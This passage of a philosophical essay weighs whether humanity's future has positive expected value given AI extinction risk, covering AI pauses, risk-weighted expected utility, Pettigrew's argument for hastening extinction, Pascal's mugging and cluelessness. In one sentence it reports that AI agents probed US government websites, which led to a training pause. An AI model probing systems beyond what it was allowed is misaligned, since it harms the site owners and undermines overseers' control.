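Nobody can simply choose when advanced AI is built, and Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause could go wrong. If it comes too early and nothing bad happens, people may refuse to pause again when it matters. Development might move to less careful countries or into secret military programs. Computing hardware could keep improving during the pause, making progress afterwards sudden and harder to control. A temporary ban might also become permanent, in which case, in his view, everyone now alive would die at the usual age. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely these outcomes are, so they can't show that a pause would do more harm than good.

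He worries least about a pause in which a company that is ahead of its rivals uses its lead to take extra precautions, because it ends by itself when the rivals catch up. But the leading companies are only months apart, which limits how much safety they could gain this way. A government ban could last longer, and an international one could also stop development from moving abroad, but both would need more enforcement and would be harder to end.

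AI companies now face a version of this choice. Häggström criticized an earlier essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for insisting that pushing ahead was the only way. In September 2026 Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Later that month OpenAI paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites, the Associated Press reported. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The length of the pause therefore depends on evidence about safety, as in Bostrom's model with tests, and OpenAI decides when that evidence is good enough.

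## What changes for a risk-averse chooser

In 2025, a writer who thinks AI will more likely than not kill everyone within 20 years came up with a button that kills you with a probability of 60 percent and sends you to a utopia for billions of years with a probability of 15 percent. The writer admitted to being very scared of pressing it despite its enormous expected value. If nothing happens in the remaining 25 percent of cases and the utopia lasts a billion years, pressing the button gives you more than 150 million years to live on average, compared with perhaps 50 if you don't press it.

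Many people would refuse to press a button that carried a high chance of death and a small chance of something wonderful. Humanity faces a similar gamble on the gloomier estimates of AI risk. If it is reasonable to refuse the button, such a future may not be better than nothing, even if its expected value is positive.

### Two reasons to refuse

One reason is that extra years have diminishing value, which Bostrom included in his timing model. Suppose a billion years of utopia are three times as good as the rest of an ordinary life. If the rest of an ordinary life is worth 1, pressing the button is worth 0.15 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.7, and not pressing it is worth 1. Pressing is better only if the utopia is more than five times as good as the rest of an ordinary life.

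The other reason is aversion to risk itself, which can remain even when every extra unit of good is worth as much as the last. In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, Wilkinson describes a donor with $50 who can give to one of two charities. One will certainly cure one person of blindness. The other has a 1 in 100 chance of persuading a government to pay for better sanitation, which would save 101 people from blindness. Curing the hundredth person matters as much as curing the first, so the gamble's expected value of 1.01 cures is higher than that of the certain cure. Some donors would still choose the certain cure, because the gamble has a 99% chance of achieving nothing.

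Diminishing returns change the value we assign to each outcome, but we still multiply that value by the outcome's probability. So if extinction is worth zero, its probability still can't change the sign of the total. To get a different result, we have to change how we use probabilities in the calculation.

### Giving worse outcomes more weight

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed the best-known rule of this kind, risk-weighted expected utility. Start with the value of the worst possible outcome. Then go up through the outcomes one at a time, and add each improvement multiplied by a function r of the chance of getting at least that much. For three outcomes worth u₁, u₂ and u₃, from worst to best, the result is

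REU = u₁ + r(chance of at least u₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(chance of u₃) × (u₃ − u₂).

The function r rises from 0 to 1 as the probability does. If r(x) = x, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. If r(x) = x², a 50 percent chance of an improvement counts as 25 percent and a 10 percent chance counts as 1 percent. Squaring a probability gives the chance that two independent draws both succeed, so this version gives the average value of the worse of two futures drawn at random.

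In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) illustrates the rule with a birdwatcher called Sheila, who enjoys every new species equally. At one nature reserve she is certain to see 49 new species. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second reserve has an expected value of 50, but with r(x) = x² its risk-weighted value is 25, so she goes to the first.

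The rule also fits a pattern of choices that expected utility can't explain. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. But most also prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. In both cases the riskier option gives up an 11 percent chance of $1 million for a 10 percent chance of $5 million, so someone who maximizes expected utility must choose the riskier option both times or neither time. Under Buchak's rule, a person can consistently choose the certain $1 million in the first case and the riskier option in the second, where neither option is safe.

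Mogensen (2024) reports in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* that Buchak considers it close to the limit of reasonable caution to care five times as much about the worse half of the outcomes as about the better half. With r(x) = x², the worse half gets three times the weight of the better half, which is well within that limit.

### How extinction risk can change the sign

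Suppose, for illustration, that extinction is worth 0 and is the worst possible outcome, survival is worth 100, and the risk of extinction is 90 percent. The expected value is then 10. With r(x) = x², the risk-weighted value is 0.1² × 100 = 1. The future is worth much less to the risk-averse person, but its value is still positive.

The deaths in an extinction matter more under this rule than in an expected-value calculation. If extinction is worth −1 instead of 0, the expected value is positive when the risk is below about 99 percent, but the risk-weighted value is positive only when the risk is below about 90 percent. If survival is worth 1,000 times the harm of extinction, these limits rise to 99.9 and 96.8 percent, respectively.

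The bigger change comes from outcomes much worse than extinction. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of a hellish future worth −100, a 90 percent chance of extinction and a 9 percent chance of a good future worth 100. The expected value is 9 − 1 = 8. The risk-weighted value is

−100 + 0.99² × 100 + 0.09² × 100 = −100 + 98.01 + 0.81 = −1.18.

The rule nearly doubles the weight of the hellish future, from 1 percent to 1.99 percent, which is the chance that at least one of the two random draws is hellish. It cuts the weight of the good future from 9 percent to 0.81 percent, the chance that both draws are good.

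The table keeps nine good worlds for every hellish one among the futures where humanity survives, and varies only the risk of extinction.

| Risk of extinction | Expected value | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | 62 |
| 50% | 40 | 10.5 |
| 75% | 20 | 0.1 |
| 90% | 8 | −1.18 |
| 99% | 0.8 | −0.19 |

The expected value is positive in every row, but the risk-weighted value becomes negative when the risk of extinction rises above about 76 percent. Two people who are equally averse to risk and agree about the worlds where humanity survives can therefore disagree about whether the future is better than nothing if only one of them expects AI to kill everyone.

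The value of a one-point cut in risk now also depends on how high the risk is to begin with. Cutting it from 90 percent to 89 lowers the risk-weighted total from −1.18 to −1.21. A larger cut helps if it brings the risk below about 86 percent, and a cut to 50 percent raises the total to 10.5. So a risk-averse pessimist could value a big safety improvement highly while seeing no benefit in a small one.

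This result gives some reason to doubt the rule. A person who follows it values certain extinction at 0 and certain survival, with its one-in-ten chance of hell, at 62. Yet she values a gamble with a 10 percent chance of that survival and a 90 percent chance of extinction at −1.18, which is lower than either. She would therefore choose certain extinction over the gamble, even though she would be pleased to learn that humanity would survive.

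Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, describe a similar puzzle with two planets. The civilization on each has a 70 percent chance of becoming a utopia worth 100 and a 30 percent chance of becoming a dystopia worth −100. With r(x) = x², this gamble is worth −2 on a single planet, so a person who follows the rule would prefer that planet to be lifeless. Humans can go extinct now, or first wait to see whether they can reach the other planet and end the gamble there too, which has an even chance of being possible. The rule values going extinct now at −2 and waiting at −15.5, even though waiting might prevent a gamble that the person considers worse than nothing. This is because the chance of two lifeless planets takes more weight from the utopia than from the dystopia.

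A defender of the rule can reply that a risk-averse person cares about the whole spread of outcomes, so she shouldn't expect a mixture of two gambles to have a value between theirs. This reply explains the result but probably won't persuade anyone who finds it absurd.

### Pettigrew's argument for hastening extinction

Pettigrew uses Buchak's rule to challenge longtermism, the view that protecting and improving the long-run future is the most urgent global priority. He accepts that the best outcome is the one with the most human happiness minus suffering. But people also need a rule for pursuing that goal when they don't know what will happen, and he argues that the goal doesn't require them to maximize its expected value.

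He imagines a donor who can keep her money or give it to one of two charities. The Happy Future Fund lowers the risk of extinction by one in 100,000. The Quiet End Foundation works for a painless end to humanity and raises the risk by the same amount. A value of 1 represents one year of one person's life at an extraordinary level of happiness. The last column of the table shows each future's weight when r(x) = x^1.5, which is less risk-averse than squaring.

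| Future | Value | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billion happy years for 10 billion people | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | 99% | 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | 1.5% |
| A billion miserable years for 10 billion people | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1.5 in 10 million |

In expected value, the long happy future adds 100 times as much as the long miserable one subtracts. The Happy Future Fund's work is therefore worth about a billion happy years of life. If the same money could save a hundred young children from a fatal illness, it would add only about 7,000 years.

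The risk-weighted calculation reverses this ranking. The miserable future now subtracts nearly five times as much value as the happy one adds, and the future's total value falls from about 10¹⁴ to about −10¹². Since the Happy Future Fund makes every future in which humanity survives more likely, including the miserable one, keeping the money is better than giving it to the Fund, and giving it to the Quiet End Foundation is better still. The donor doesn't have to be unusually risk-averse to reach this result. With the same r, Sheila would choose 36 species for certain over a 50% chance of 100.

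Pettigrew then argues that even a donor who doesn't mind risk should choose this way. He describes a climber leading eight people roped together. She can continue to the summit, where a fall would badly injure everyone, or turn back. Five would want to go on and three would not, and she has no time to ask them. He thinks she should turn back, because when a choice could harm others, we should combine their attitudes to risk and give extra weight to the cautious. Most people are risk-averse, and he expects future people to be too, so he concludes that everyone should apply a cautious rule to the future.

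He doesn't recommend giving money to anything like the Quiet End Foundation. He expects many people to find the conclusion so unacceptable that they reject one of the premises, either that the best outcome is the one with the most happiness minus suffering or that morality is only about producing good outcomes. He remains undecided. One could also reject the decision rule, or deny that moral choices should depend on anyone's attitude to risk.

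### Whose attitude to risk?

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh explain the climbing case more simply, by saying that people should avoid exposing others to serious harm without their consent. This also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even if she doesn't know how the patient feels about risk in general. If this explanation is right, the case gives no reason to adopt other people's caution when choosing for them.

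They also argue that using other people's attitudes to risk fails when our choices affect who will exist. Suppose a couple can either have a child now, who is equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy and will grow up to dislike risk, or wait and have a different child, who will certainly be fairly satisfied and will grow up to love risk. The first child's attitude would favour waiting and the second's would favour the gamble, so by this standard the couple should have made the other choice whichever child they have. Pettigrew suggests that we can at least be cautious if every population that might exist would want us to be. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that this condition would hold, and think the problem would return if some possible populations were more cautious than others.

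Mogensen objects that adding up everyone's welfare before applying a cautious rule doesn't respect people's attitudes to risk. *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), Pettigrew's reply to an early draft of Mogensen's paper, gives an example. Asa and Bea can each have 2 units of welfare for certain, or we can toss a coin to decide which of them gets 5 and which gets nothing. Both are cautious enough to prefer the certain 2. But the coin toss always produces a total of 5 and the safe option a total of 4, so a person who cares about the total must choose the coin toss, however cautious they are. Even if we adopt Asa's and Bea's own attitude to risk, we end up doing what neither of them wants.

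Pettigrew answers that we have to justify our choice of risk attitude to the people affected, but not our final decision, because the decision also depends on what we value. We value total welfare, while Asa and Bea are thinking about their own. Mogensen doubts that Asa and Bea would accept this as respect. He thinks that if we owe people a justification because we respect them, we should also care that both of them prefer the other option. His objection seems right, and it makes the stronger version of Pettigrew's argument hard to defend.

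Alternatively, we could calculate each person's risk-weighted welfare separately and then combine the results. But this requires a welfare level for every person in every outcome, and most future people will exist in only some outcomes. We could assign zero welfare to people who never exist, but Mogensen thinks that saying they have a welfare level is as strange as saying that logic has a temperature. He concludes that respect for other people's caution probably has little bearing on the long-run future. His objection doesn't apply to a person who is cautious on her own account, so it doesn't refute the weaker version of Pettigrew's argument.

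### One gamble or many

Good and bad luck tend to even out over the many risky choices people make in their lives. Thoma (2019) argues in *Risk aversion and the long run* that if people choose a plan for the whole series of choices, following Buchak's rule leads to approximately the same decisions as maximizing expected utility.

Suppose the safe reserve in Sheila's example offers 40 species instead of 49, and she still uses r(x) = x². For a single trip, the risky reserve is worth 25, so she chooses the safe one. For ten independent trips, always choosing the safe reserve is worth 400 and always choosing the risky one is worth about 412, so if she plans all ten together, she should choose the risky reserve every time. She is as cautious as before, but she is now very unlikely to see nothing across all ten trips.

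Wilkinson replies that cautious rules still lead to different choices in some important cases, including decisions with very high stakes and those near the end of a person's life. Extinction is an extreme example, because humanity can lose its future only once, so the outcomes can't average out over repeated tries. A donor might make hundreds of gifts to reduce the risk, but all of them would be bets on the same future. If that future turns out to be miserable, every gift that helped bring it about will have contributed to the misery. The trips to the nature reserve become safer together only because a bad result on one doesn't make a bad result on the next more likely. The long-run argument is therefore a good reason to maximize expected value in everyday choices, but it does little to show that we must do so when choosing whether humanity has a future.

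### How much depends on the worst outcome

Pettigrew's result holds for any probability of extinction when r(x) = x^1.5 or a more cautious function, but it is much more sensitive to his figures for the long miserable future. He puts the probability of that future at one in 10 million. With r(x) = x^1.5 and his other figures unchanged, lowering it to one in 25 million makes the Happy Future Fund the better choice. With r(x) = x², it would have to be below about one in 100 million. Nobody has evidence that could tell these probabilities apart, and people disagree by far more than this about how common the worst worlds would be.

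The result also depends on Pettigrew's assumption that the miserable future is exactly as bad as the happy one is good. If art, knowledge and friendship made the happy future three times as valuable, without making the miserable one any worse, a donor with r(x) = x^1.5 would prefer to prevent extinction. A donor with r(x) = x^1.6 would prefer this only if the happy future were more than nine times as valuable. If suffering counts for more than happiness, the argument for the Quiet End Foundation gets stronger.

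A risk-averse person can also try to make the miserable future less likely without making extinction more likely. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that, for any given reduction in the chance of misery, it is better to shift that probability to good or mediocre futures than to extinction, whatever one's attitude to risk. Like DiGiovanni, they warn that trying to cause extinction could backfire. In the earlier example with a 90 percent risk of extinction, shifting the 1 percent chance of hell to a good future raises the risk-weighted value from −1.18 to 1, while shifting it to extinction raises the value only to 0.81.

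This option doesn't always make the Happy Future Fund the better choice. Pettigrew considers a version in which both charities also improve the futures where humanity survives. With r(x) = x^1.5, the Happy Future Fund soon becomes the better choice. With r(x) = x², the Quiet End Foundation remains better even if both charities make the miserable future nine times less likely relative to the mediocre one. For a donor that cautious, the remaining chance of misery, about one in 90 million, still outweighs everything the Happy Future Fund could add.

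## Tiny probabilities, enormous values and unknown odds

Pettigrew's conclusion depends on whether a long miserable future has a probability of one in 10 million or one in 25 million. Ordinary expected value can also depend on such small probabilities, because a large enough outcome can dominate the total however unlikely it is. Some critics think no sensible person should let probabilities this small decide anything. Others think nobody knows the odds well enough to do the calculation.

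### Pascal's mugging

In a puzzle called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with an enormous reward. Pascal doesn't believe him, but admits there is a tiny chance that the mugger is telling the truth. The mugger then raises the reward until it makes up for the odds. If Pascal puts the chance at one in a trillion, an offer of a thousand trillion extra days of happy life is worth a thousand days in expectation. That is worth far more to him than his wallet, so he has to hand it over if he maximizes expected value.

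*A response to Matthews on AI Risk* points out that Bostrom published the best-known version of Pascal's mugging in 2009, but that the idea came from Yudkowsky, who presented it as an unsolved problem. The essay responds to the journalist Dylan Matthews, who had met people at a conference who thought reducing AI risk was enormously important even if the chance of success was arbitrarily small. It argues that the chance is not that small. It quotes Rob Wiblin, who put a campaign volunteer's chance of swinging a US presidential election between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million, and had never heard anyone reject volunteering just because the odds were low and the stakes high. A commenter defended Matthews, saying that nobody has evidence that a $1,000 donation to AI research has even a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of saving humanity rather than a much smaller one. Wiblin's comparison shows that low odds are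 not a sufficient reason to refuse, but it doesn't establish what a particular donor's odds are.

The chance that humanity survives is much larger than either figure. A 10 percent chance isn't tiny, and people take smaller chances seriously when they buy insurance. Tiny probabilities enter the calculation through F, the value of survival, because some hypotheses about how many people will live are very unlikely but involve enormous populations. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, collects estimates from 30 billion future people to 10⁵⁸. The table combines four of these estimates with invented probabilities.

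| Future lives if humanity survives | Probability | Contribution to the expected number |
|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 50% | 1.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| 10¹⁴ | 49% | 4.9 × 10¹³ |
| 10²⁴ | 1% | 10²² |
| 10⁵⁸ | 1 in a billion | 10⁴⁹ |

Almost all of the total comes from the last row. The row above it would contribute more only if the last row's probability were below one in 10³⁶. Anyone who says the future is worth 10⁴⁹ lives in expectation is therefore relying on a hypothesis they think is almost certainly false.

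A positive expected value requires much less. At a 90 percent risk, survival must be worth more than nine times the harm of extinction, or 72 billion good lives if each death is as bad as one life is good. Someone who deletes the last two rows of the table still expects about 49 trillion lives, which is enough even at a 99.9 percent risk if those lives are good on average. The claim fails only for someone who is sure of the first row, because with 30 billion future lives the expected value is positive only if the risk is below about 79 percent.

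### The devil's tickets

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) build a paradox from a series of offers similar to the mugger's. You are on your deathbed, there is no afterlife, and God gives you a ticket for one more happy year. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten happy years with a probability of 99.9 percent, and you accept. He then offers 100 years at 99.8 percent, and keeps making offers that multiply the years by ten and cut the probability by a thousandth of its current value. After 50,000 swaps, you hold a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working, and you die that night.

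Each swap seems worth making, but together they exchange a guaranteed year of life for almost certain death, and it is hard to say where you should have stopped. After about 2,300 swaps, with more than 47,000 still to go, the ticket has a 10 percent chance of working, the same as the chance of survival when the risk of extinction is 90 percent.

Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value such gambles is reckless, timid or non-transitive, and that each option is unattractive. On a *reckless* theory, each ticket in the series is better than all those before it. For any certain good and any probability, however small, some finite prize is large enough to make the gamble better. This is nearly the same as what other philosophers call fanaticism. On a *timid* theory, some ticket is not better than the one before, because no increase in the prize could make up for a tiny drop in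 its probability. On a *non-transitive* theory, every ticket is better than the one before, yet the last is not better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas mostly set non-transitivity aside, though they accept that their argument may reasonably make it more attractive.

Maximizing expected value is reckless if there is no upper limit on the value of an outcome, as on the total view. Risk aversion of Buchak's kind doesn't prevent this. If we square probabilities, a one-in-a-million chance counts as one in a trillion, but a large enough prize would still make the gamble worth taking.

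Recklessness also has strange consequences. In the St Petersburg game, you toss a coin until it lands heads. You win 2 units of value if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, and so on), so the total is infinite. This makes the game worth more than any prize you can win, so whatever you win, you should wish you could trade it for another game. Beckstead and Thomas show that similar games arise for any reckless theory, even one that doesn't use expected value.

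Reckless people also have to prefer any chance of an infinite good, however small, to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who can either build a wonderful but finite utopia or look for a way to create infinite value, though they are nearly certain that this is impossible. If they are reckless, they will probably spend nearly all their resources on the search. Each failure makes them more certain that the search is hopeless, but they keep going as long as they think it has any chance of success.

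### Wilkinson's defence

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) accepts such conclusions. Wilkinson imagines a donor with $2,000 who can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research on running minds on positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson thinks it is the better choice, even if that chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

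He agrees that this sounds absurd but doesn't trust our intuitions about small probabilities. In one study he cites, many people considered an operation with a 1 percent chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. In another, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when its false-positive rate was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million. These mistakes are a reason to distrust the feeling that a tiny chance is worth nothing, but they don't show how much it is worth.

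His most original argument concerns the Indus Valley civilization, a Bronze Age society about which we know little. On the total view, the value of an outcome includes everyone who has ever lived, so our uncertainty about that civilization is part of our uncertainty about the total. Suppose you reject fanaticism and think that a tiny chance of saving people, however many, is no better than saving one person for certain. Saving one person raises the total by one, which hardly changes the chance of reaching any particular level if the total was already extremely uncertain. A tiny chance of an enormous addition can raise that chance more, at every level, so it seems you have to prefer the gamble.

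But you also know that if you spent years digging and found out exactly how good or bad life in the Indus Valley was, you would judge the gamble no better than the certain life, whatever you found. So you have to prefer the gamble now while knowing that more information would make you stop preferring it. Wilkinson thinks this is more irrational than fanaticism.

The argument works only if our uncertainty makes extreme totals fairly likely and we judge choices by the total value of the universe, not by the difference we make. Russell and Goodsell have objected to the related argument about ancient Egypt, and Wilkinson tries to answer their objections in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*. Even if he succeeds, his argument shows that rejecting fanaticism has unwelcome implications, and Beckstead and Thomas show that accepting it does too.

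### Putting a ceiling on value

The simplest timid view is that value has an upper limit. Someone already close to the limit has no reason to accept the devil's next swap, because living ten times as long would add almost no value.

Beckstead and Thomas illustrate the drawback of such a limit with a coin toss. Heads gives you 10¹⁰ happy years, and tails gives you an hour of misery. You can raise the prize to 10⁸⁰ happy years by accepting one more second of misery on tails. If the value of 10¹⁰ happy years is close enough to the limit, you should refuse.

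A limit on value can also make present choices depend on distant events. If wonderful things happened long ago in remote galaxies, the universe's total value may already be near the limit, and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty would add almost nothing. Even with a limit, a long shot can still be the better choice. In another of their examples, the historians of a utopia are nearly certain that the past was good too, but they can't rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible one. People there can either give everyone alive a modest benefit or choose an option that helps just a few people, and only if the conspiracy is real. If the past was good, total value is already near the limit and the first option adds almost nothing, so the second can be better.

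A more serious problem for estimating the value of the future is that there may be a limit on how good it can be but not on how bad. Beckstead and Thomas find it especially hard to believe that additional years of misery become less and less bad. Suppose no future can be worth more than 1,000, but a future can be arbitrarily bad. At a 90 percent risk of extinction, good futures can add at most 100 to the expected value, while a one-in-a-million chance of a future worth −1 billion subtracts 1,000. Someone who limits the value of good futures to avoid fanaticism about happiness may therefore end up fanatical about suffering, unless they also accept a limit on how bad suffering can be.

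### Ignoring small chances

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714 that we should treat very small probabilities as zero. The philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have defended versions of this idea. It solves the mugger problem immediately, but it is hard to state. If we describe any future in enough detail, down to what each person eats for breakfast, its probability falls below any reasonable threshold, so we would have to ignore every possible future.

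Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better version, which ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores the extreme ends of the ranking, say the worst millionth and the best millionth, except to break ties. How finely we describe the futures then no longer matters. But if the threshold is one in a million, a chance just below it of creating 10⁸⁰ happy lives is no better than a chance just above it of creating one. And however large a certain good is, a chance just above the threshold of getting a large enough good is still better, so this version still favors long shots, though slightly less extreme ones.

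Nobody has a principled way to choose the threshold below which to ignore probabilities, and the choice can reverse the conclusion. If the threshold is one in a million, Pettigrew's long happy future (1 in 100,000) counts but his long miserable one (1 in 10 million) doesn't, so even his cautious donor would want humanity to survive. If it is one in a billion, both futures count, and the donor prefers extinction again.

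Being unsure about fanaticism may not avoid the problem either. Suppose a person thinks fanaticism is almost certainly wrong, and handles moral uncertainty by averaging across theories, weighted by their plausibility. A theory with no ceiling on value can then dominate the average, because the mugger can always promise enough to outweigh the limited contribution of theories that have one. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that on this method, any confidence at all in a reckless theory makes the person reckless. The person can avoid this by acting only on the theory that seems most plausible, but that means ignoring all the others.

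### Two extreme tails

*On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) defines fanaticism as applying to disasters as well as good outcomes, so that for every bad outcome, a tiny chance of some extreme disaster is worse. A person who lets an unlikely paradise dominate the expected value must therefore allow an unlikely hell to dominate it too.

Suppose that humanity has a 10 percent chance of survival and that ordinary surviving worlds are worth 100, so they contribute 10 to the expected value. Suppose there is also a one-in-a-trillion chance of a future worth 10²⁰, which contributes 100 million. The table shows the total for different chances of a future worth −10²⁰.

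| Chance of the enormous bad future | Expected value |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 trillion | about +90 million |
| 1 in 1 trillion | +10 |
| 1 in 100 billion | about −900 million |

The argument for a positive expected value is mostly about the probability of survival and the quality of ordinary futures. These determine the sign only if the enormous good and enormous bad futures cancel exactly. Otherwise the sign depends on whether an enormous bad future is more likely than an enormous good one, and both are so improbable that nobody has evidence about either. Making the bad future larger would have the same effect as making it more probable.

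Infinite values make this worse. If there is some chance of infinite happiness and some chance of infinite suffering, the expected value includes infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Beckstead and Thomas mention the possible remedy of assuming that whatever helps our descendants flourish for a long time also gives them the best chance of achieving infinite good. That may be true, but a civilization able to create infinite good might also be able to create infinite suffering.

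A person who ignores both tails gets +10 in every row. The case for a positive expected value is therefore more secure for people who set extreme hypotheses aside than for people who use them to argue that the future is astronomically valuable. But those who set them aside must accept one of the difficulties of timidity.

### When ignorance cancels out

The other objection applies to probabilities of any size. Every act has consequences that nobody can foresee. Helping a stranger across the road delays some drivers by a few seconds. This may change when couples conceive and so which children are born, and one of those children may have a tyrant among their descendants. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves calls cases like this "simple" and argues, against the philosopher James Lenman, that they don't stop us from making decisions. You have no more reason to expect a tyrant if you help than if you don't,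 so these possibilities cancel out and you can decide by the foreseeable benefit.

Complex cases, such as the value of survival, are harder because there are reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that powerful agents will mostly pursue things we would approve of, while DiGiovanni argues that such agents may cause vast suffering through indifference or conflict. These arguments concern different mechanisms, so there is no reason to think they cancel out.

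Some philosophers respond by using imprecise credences. A person considers every assignment of probabilities that seems reasonable, rather than just one, and calculates the expected value under each. If reasonable estimates of F run from −20 to +40, and extinction is worth zero, then a 10 percent chance of survival gives an expected value from −2 to +4. A 50 percent chance gives −10 to +20, and a 90 percent chance gives −18 to +36. Better evidence about how dangerous AI is would widen or narrow the range, but the range would always include zero.

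An expected value with no definite sign is different from an expected value of exactly zero. If the future and an empty universe were equally good, any small improvement to the future would make it better than an empty universe. But adding 1 to the range from −2 to +4 gives −1 to +5, which still has no definite sign. On a common decision rule, an option is permissible unless some alternative is better on every reasonable assignment of probabilities. Under that rule, a person with this range could permissibly choose either the future or an empty universe, before or after the improvement.

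### Complete ignorance and a slight lean

*Axiological Cluelessness* considers the possibility that we know nothing about whether the far future will be good or bad. It notes that political forecasts lose nearly all their accuracy within about five years, and that some demographers think population forecasts shouldn't go beyond about 30 years. Estimates of the value of the future cover a hundred million years or more. The paper also uses Karl Popper's argument that we can't predict the course of history because it depends on the growth of knowledge, and we can't predict what we will later know without already knowing it.

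In the preprint's strong form of cluelessness, we consider a good future of any size as likely as a bad future of the same size, so the long-run future has an expected value of zero. Preventing extinction would still save the people alive today, but would have no other expected benefit. The preprint applies this to a proposal to spend $250 billion on biosecurity to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1 percent. If extinction would eliminate 10¹⁶ good years of life, then on the most favourable estimate of the risk, the program costs about 12 cents per year of life saved. If only the 400 billion years of life left to people alive today count, the cost is 25,000 times higher, or about $3,100. (The preprint's table gives about $32, but this doesn't match its formula.) The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

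Equal probabilities for good and bad futures are a strong conclusion to draw from ignorance. The preprint's defense is that every utopia has an equally plausible dystopian counterpart. But people try to build utopias and mostly try to avoid dystopias, which may make a difference over a long period even if detailed forecasts fail. Someone who knows nothing about the technology or politics of the year one million could still think that its inhabitants would probably prefer not to suffer.

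In the weak form of cluelessness, we think good futures are slightly more likely than bad ones. According to the preprint, a 50.1 percent chance of a good future is enough to make the biosecurity program more cost-effective than the best health charities on most estimates of the risk. This figure seems much too low. If every future contains either 10¹⁶ good years or 10¹⁶ bad ones, a 50.1 percent chance of a good one gives an expected net gain of only 0.2 percent of 10¹⁶ years. With the preprint's figures for risk and cost, the program would then beat the charities on one of the six risk estimates. The chance of a good future would have to be about 66 percent for the program to beat them on four.

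If the future is very large, a tiny difference in probability can determine whether its expected value is positive or negative. According to the preprint, if 10²⁴ people may live, a 50.00000001 percent chance of a good future gives an expected value of 10¹⁴ lives. If the chance were just as far below 50 percent, the expected value would be −10¹⁴ lives. Our uncertainty about the probability is far larger than this difference, so both objections apply here.

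### Futures nobody has thought of

DiGiovanni has since developed a more general argument in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025). He argues that we can't even list many of the futures that matter, let alone give them probabilities. He calls this unawareness. He doubts that our overall impression of an option takes unknown possibilities into account precisely enough to show which of two options is better. He concludes that people who care impartially about all consequences should suspend judgment.

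Unawareness can leave the sign of F uncertain. Suppose the futures we can describe are worth 10 on average, and there is a 30 percent chance that something nobody has imagined will happen instead. If the unimagined futures could be worth anything from −100 to +100 on average, F lies between −23 and +37. To conclude that F is positive, we would need a reason to think that the unimagined futures are worth more than about −23 on average. Studying the futures we can describe can't directly give us that reason, though past surprises might if they tell us something about future ones.

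The argument is still in dispute. In June 2026, DiGiovanni (2026) reformulated it in a post also called *Cluelessness* and asked for critiques. The same day, Tremlett and Will Aldred announced an essay competition on it, with a prize of up to $50,000 for an original solution or a decisive objection. One selected entry, *The Train to Arbitraryland*, objects that no clear line separates problems we understand well enough to trust our best guess from those where we should suspend judgment. It accepts that such a line may exist but doubts that it rules out every attempt to do good impartially. This is a good objection to the claim that we are clueless about everything, but it helps less with the value of the far future, which must be among the hardest cases wherever the line falls.

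### Can a best guess replace an unknown probability?

People have to act whether or not they know the odds, and doing nothing about AI is also a choice with consequences. A commenter on the forum post *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness* argues that our probabilities should always be precise. The commenter says that even someone with very wide probability ranges will have different average estimates for different problems and can act on those averages. The commenter adds that arguments similar to Mogensen's would make us clueless about our own self-interest, yet people still plan their lives.

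This shows that we still have to choose when we're clueless, but not that our guess reflects anything about the world. If we take the midpoint of −20 and +40, F is 10, and the expected value at a 90 percent risk of extinction is +1. If one more pessimistic argument persuades us to extend the range down to −60, the midpoint is −10 and the expected value is −1. The guess depends mostly on which arguments we happened to consider reasonable. Personal decisions are also easier in one way, because people can learn from how earlier ones turned out, whereas nobody has seen how a civilization's first million years in space turn out.

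Greaves's reply that symmetric ignorance cancels works well for accidental effects, such as changes in who is born. It can't make the expected value of the future positive, because cancellation leaves zero, but it lets other considerations decide. If the long-run effects of extinction really did cancel, the deaths of eight billion people would be a decisive reason to prevent it. If those effects are complex, we can still set them aside and decide by the deaths alone, but we would be ignoring something that might matter far more, and we would need a reason for setting aside those effects and not others.

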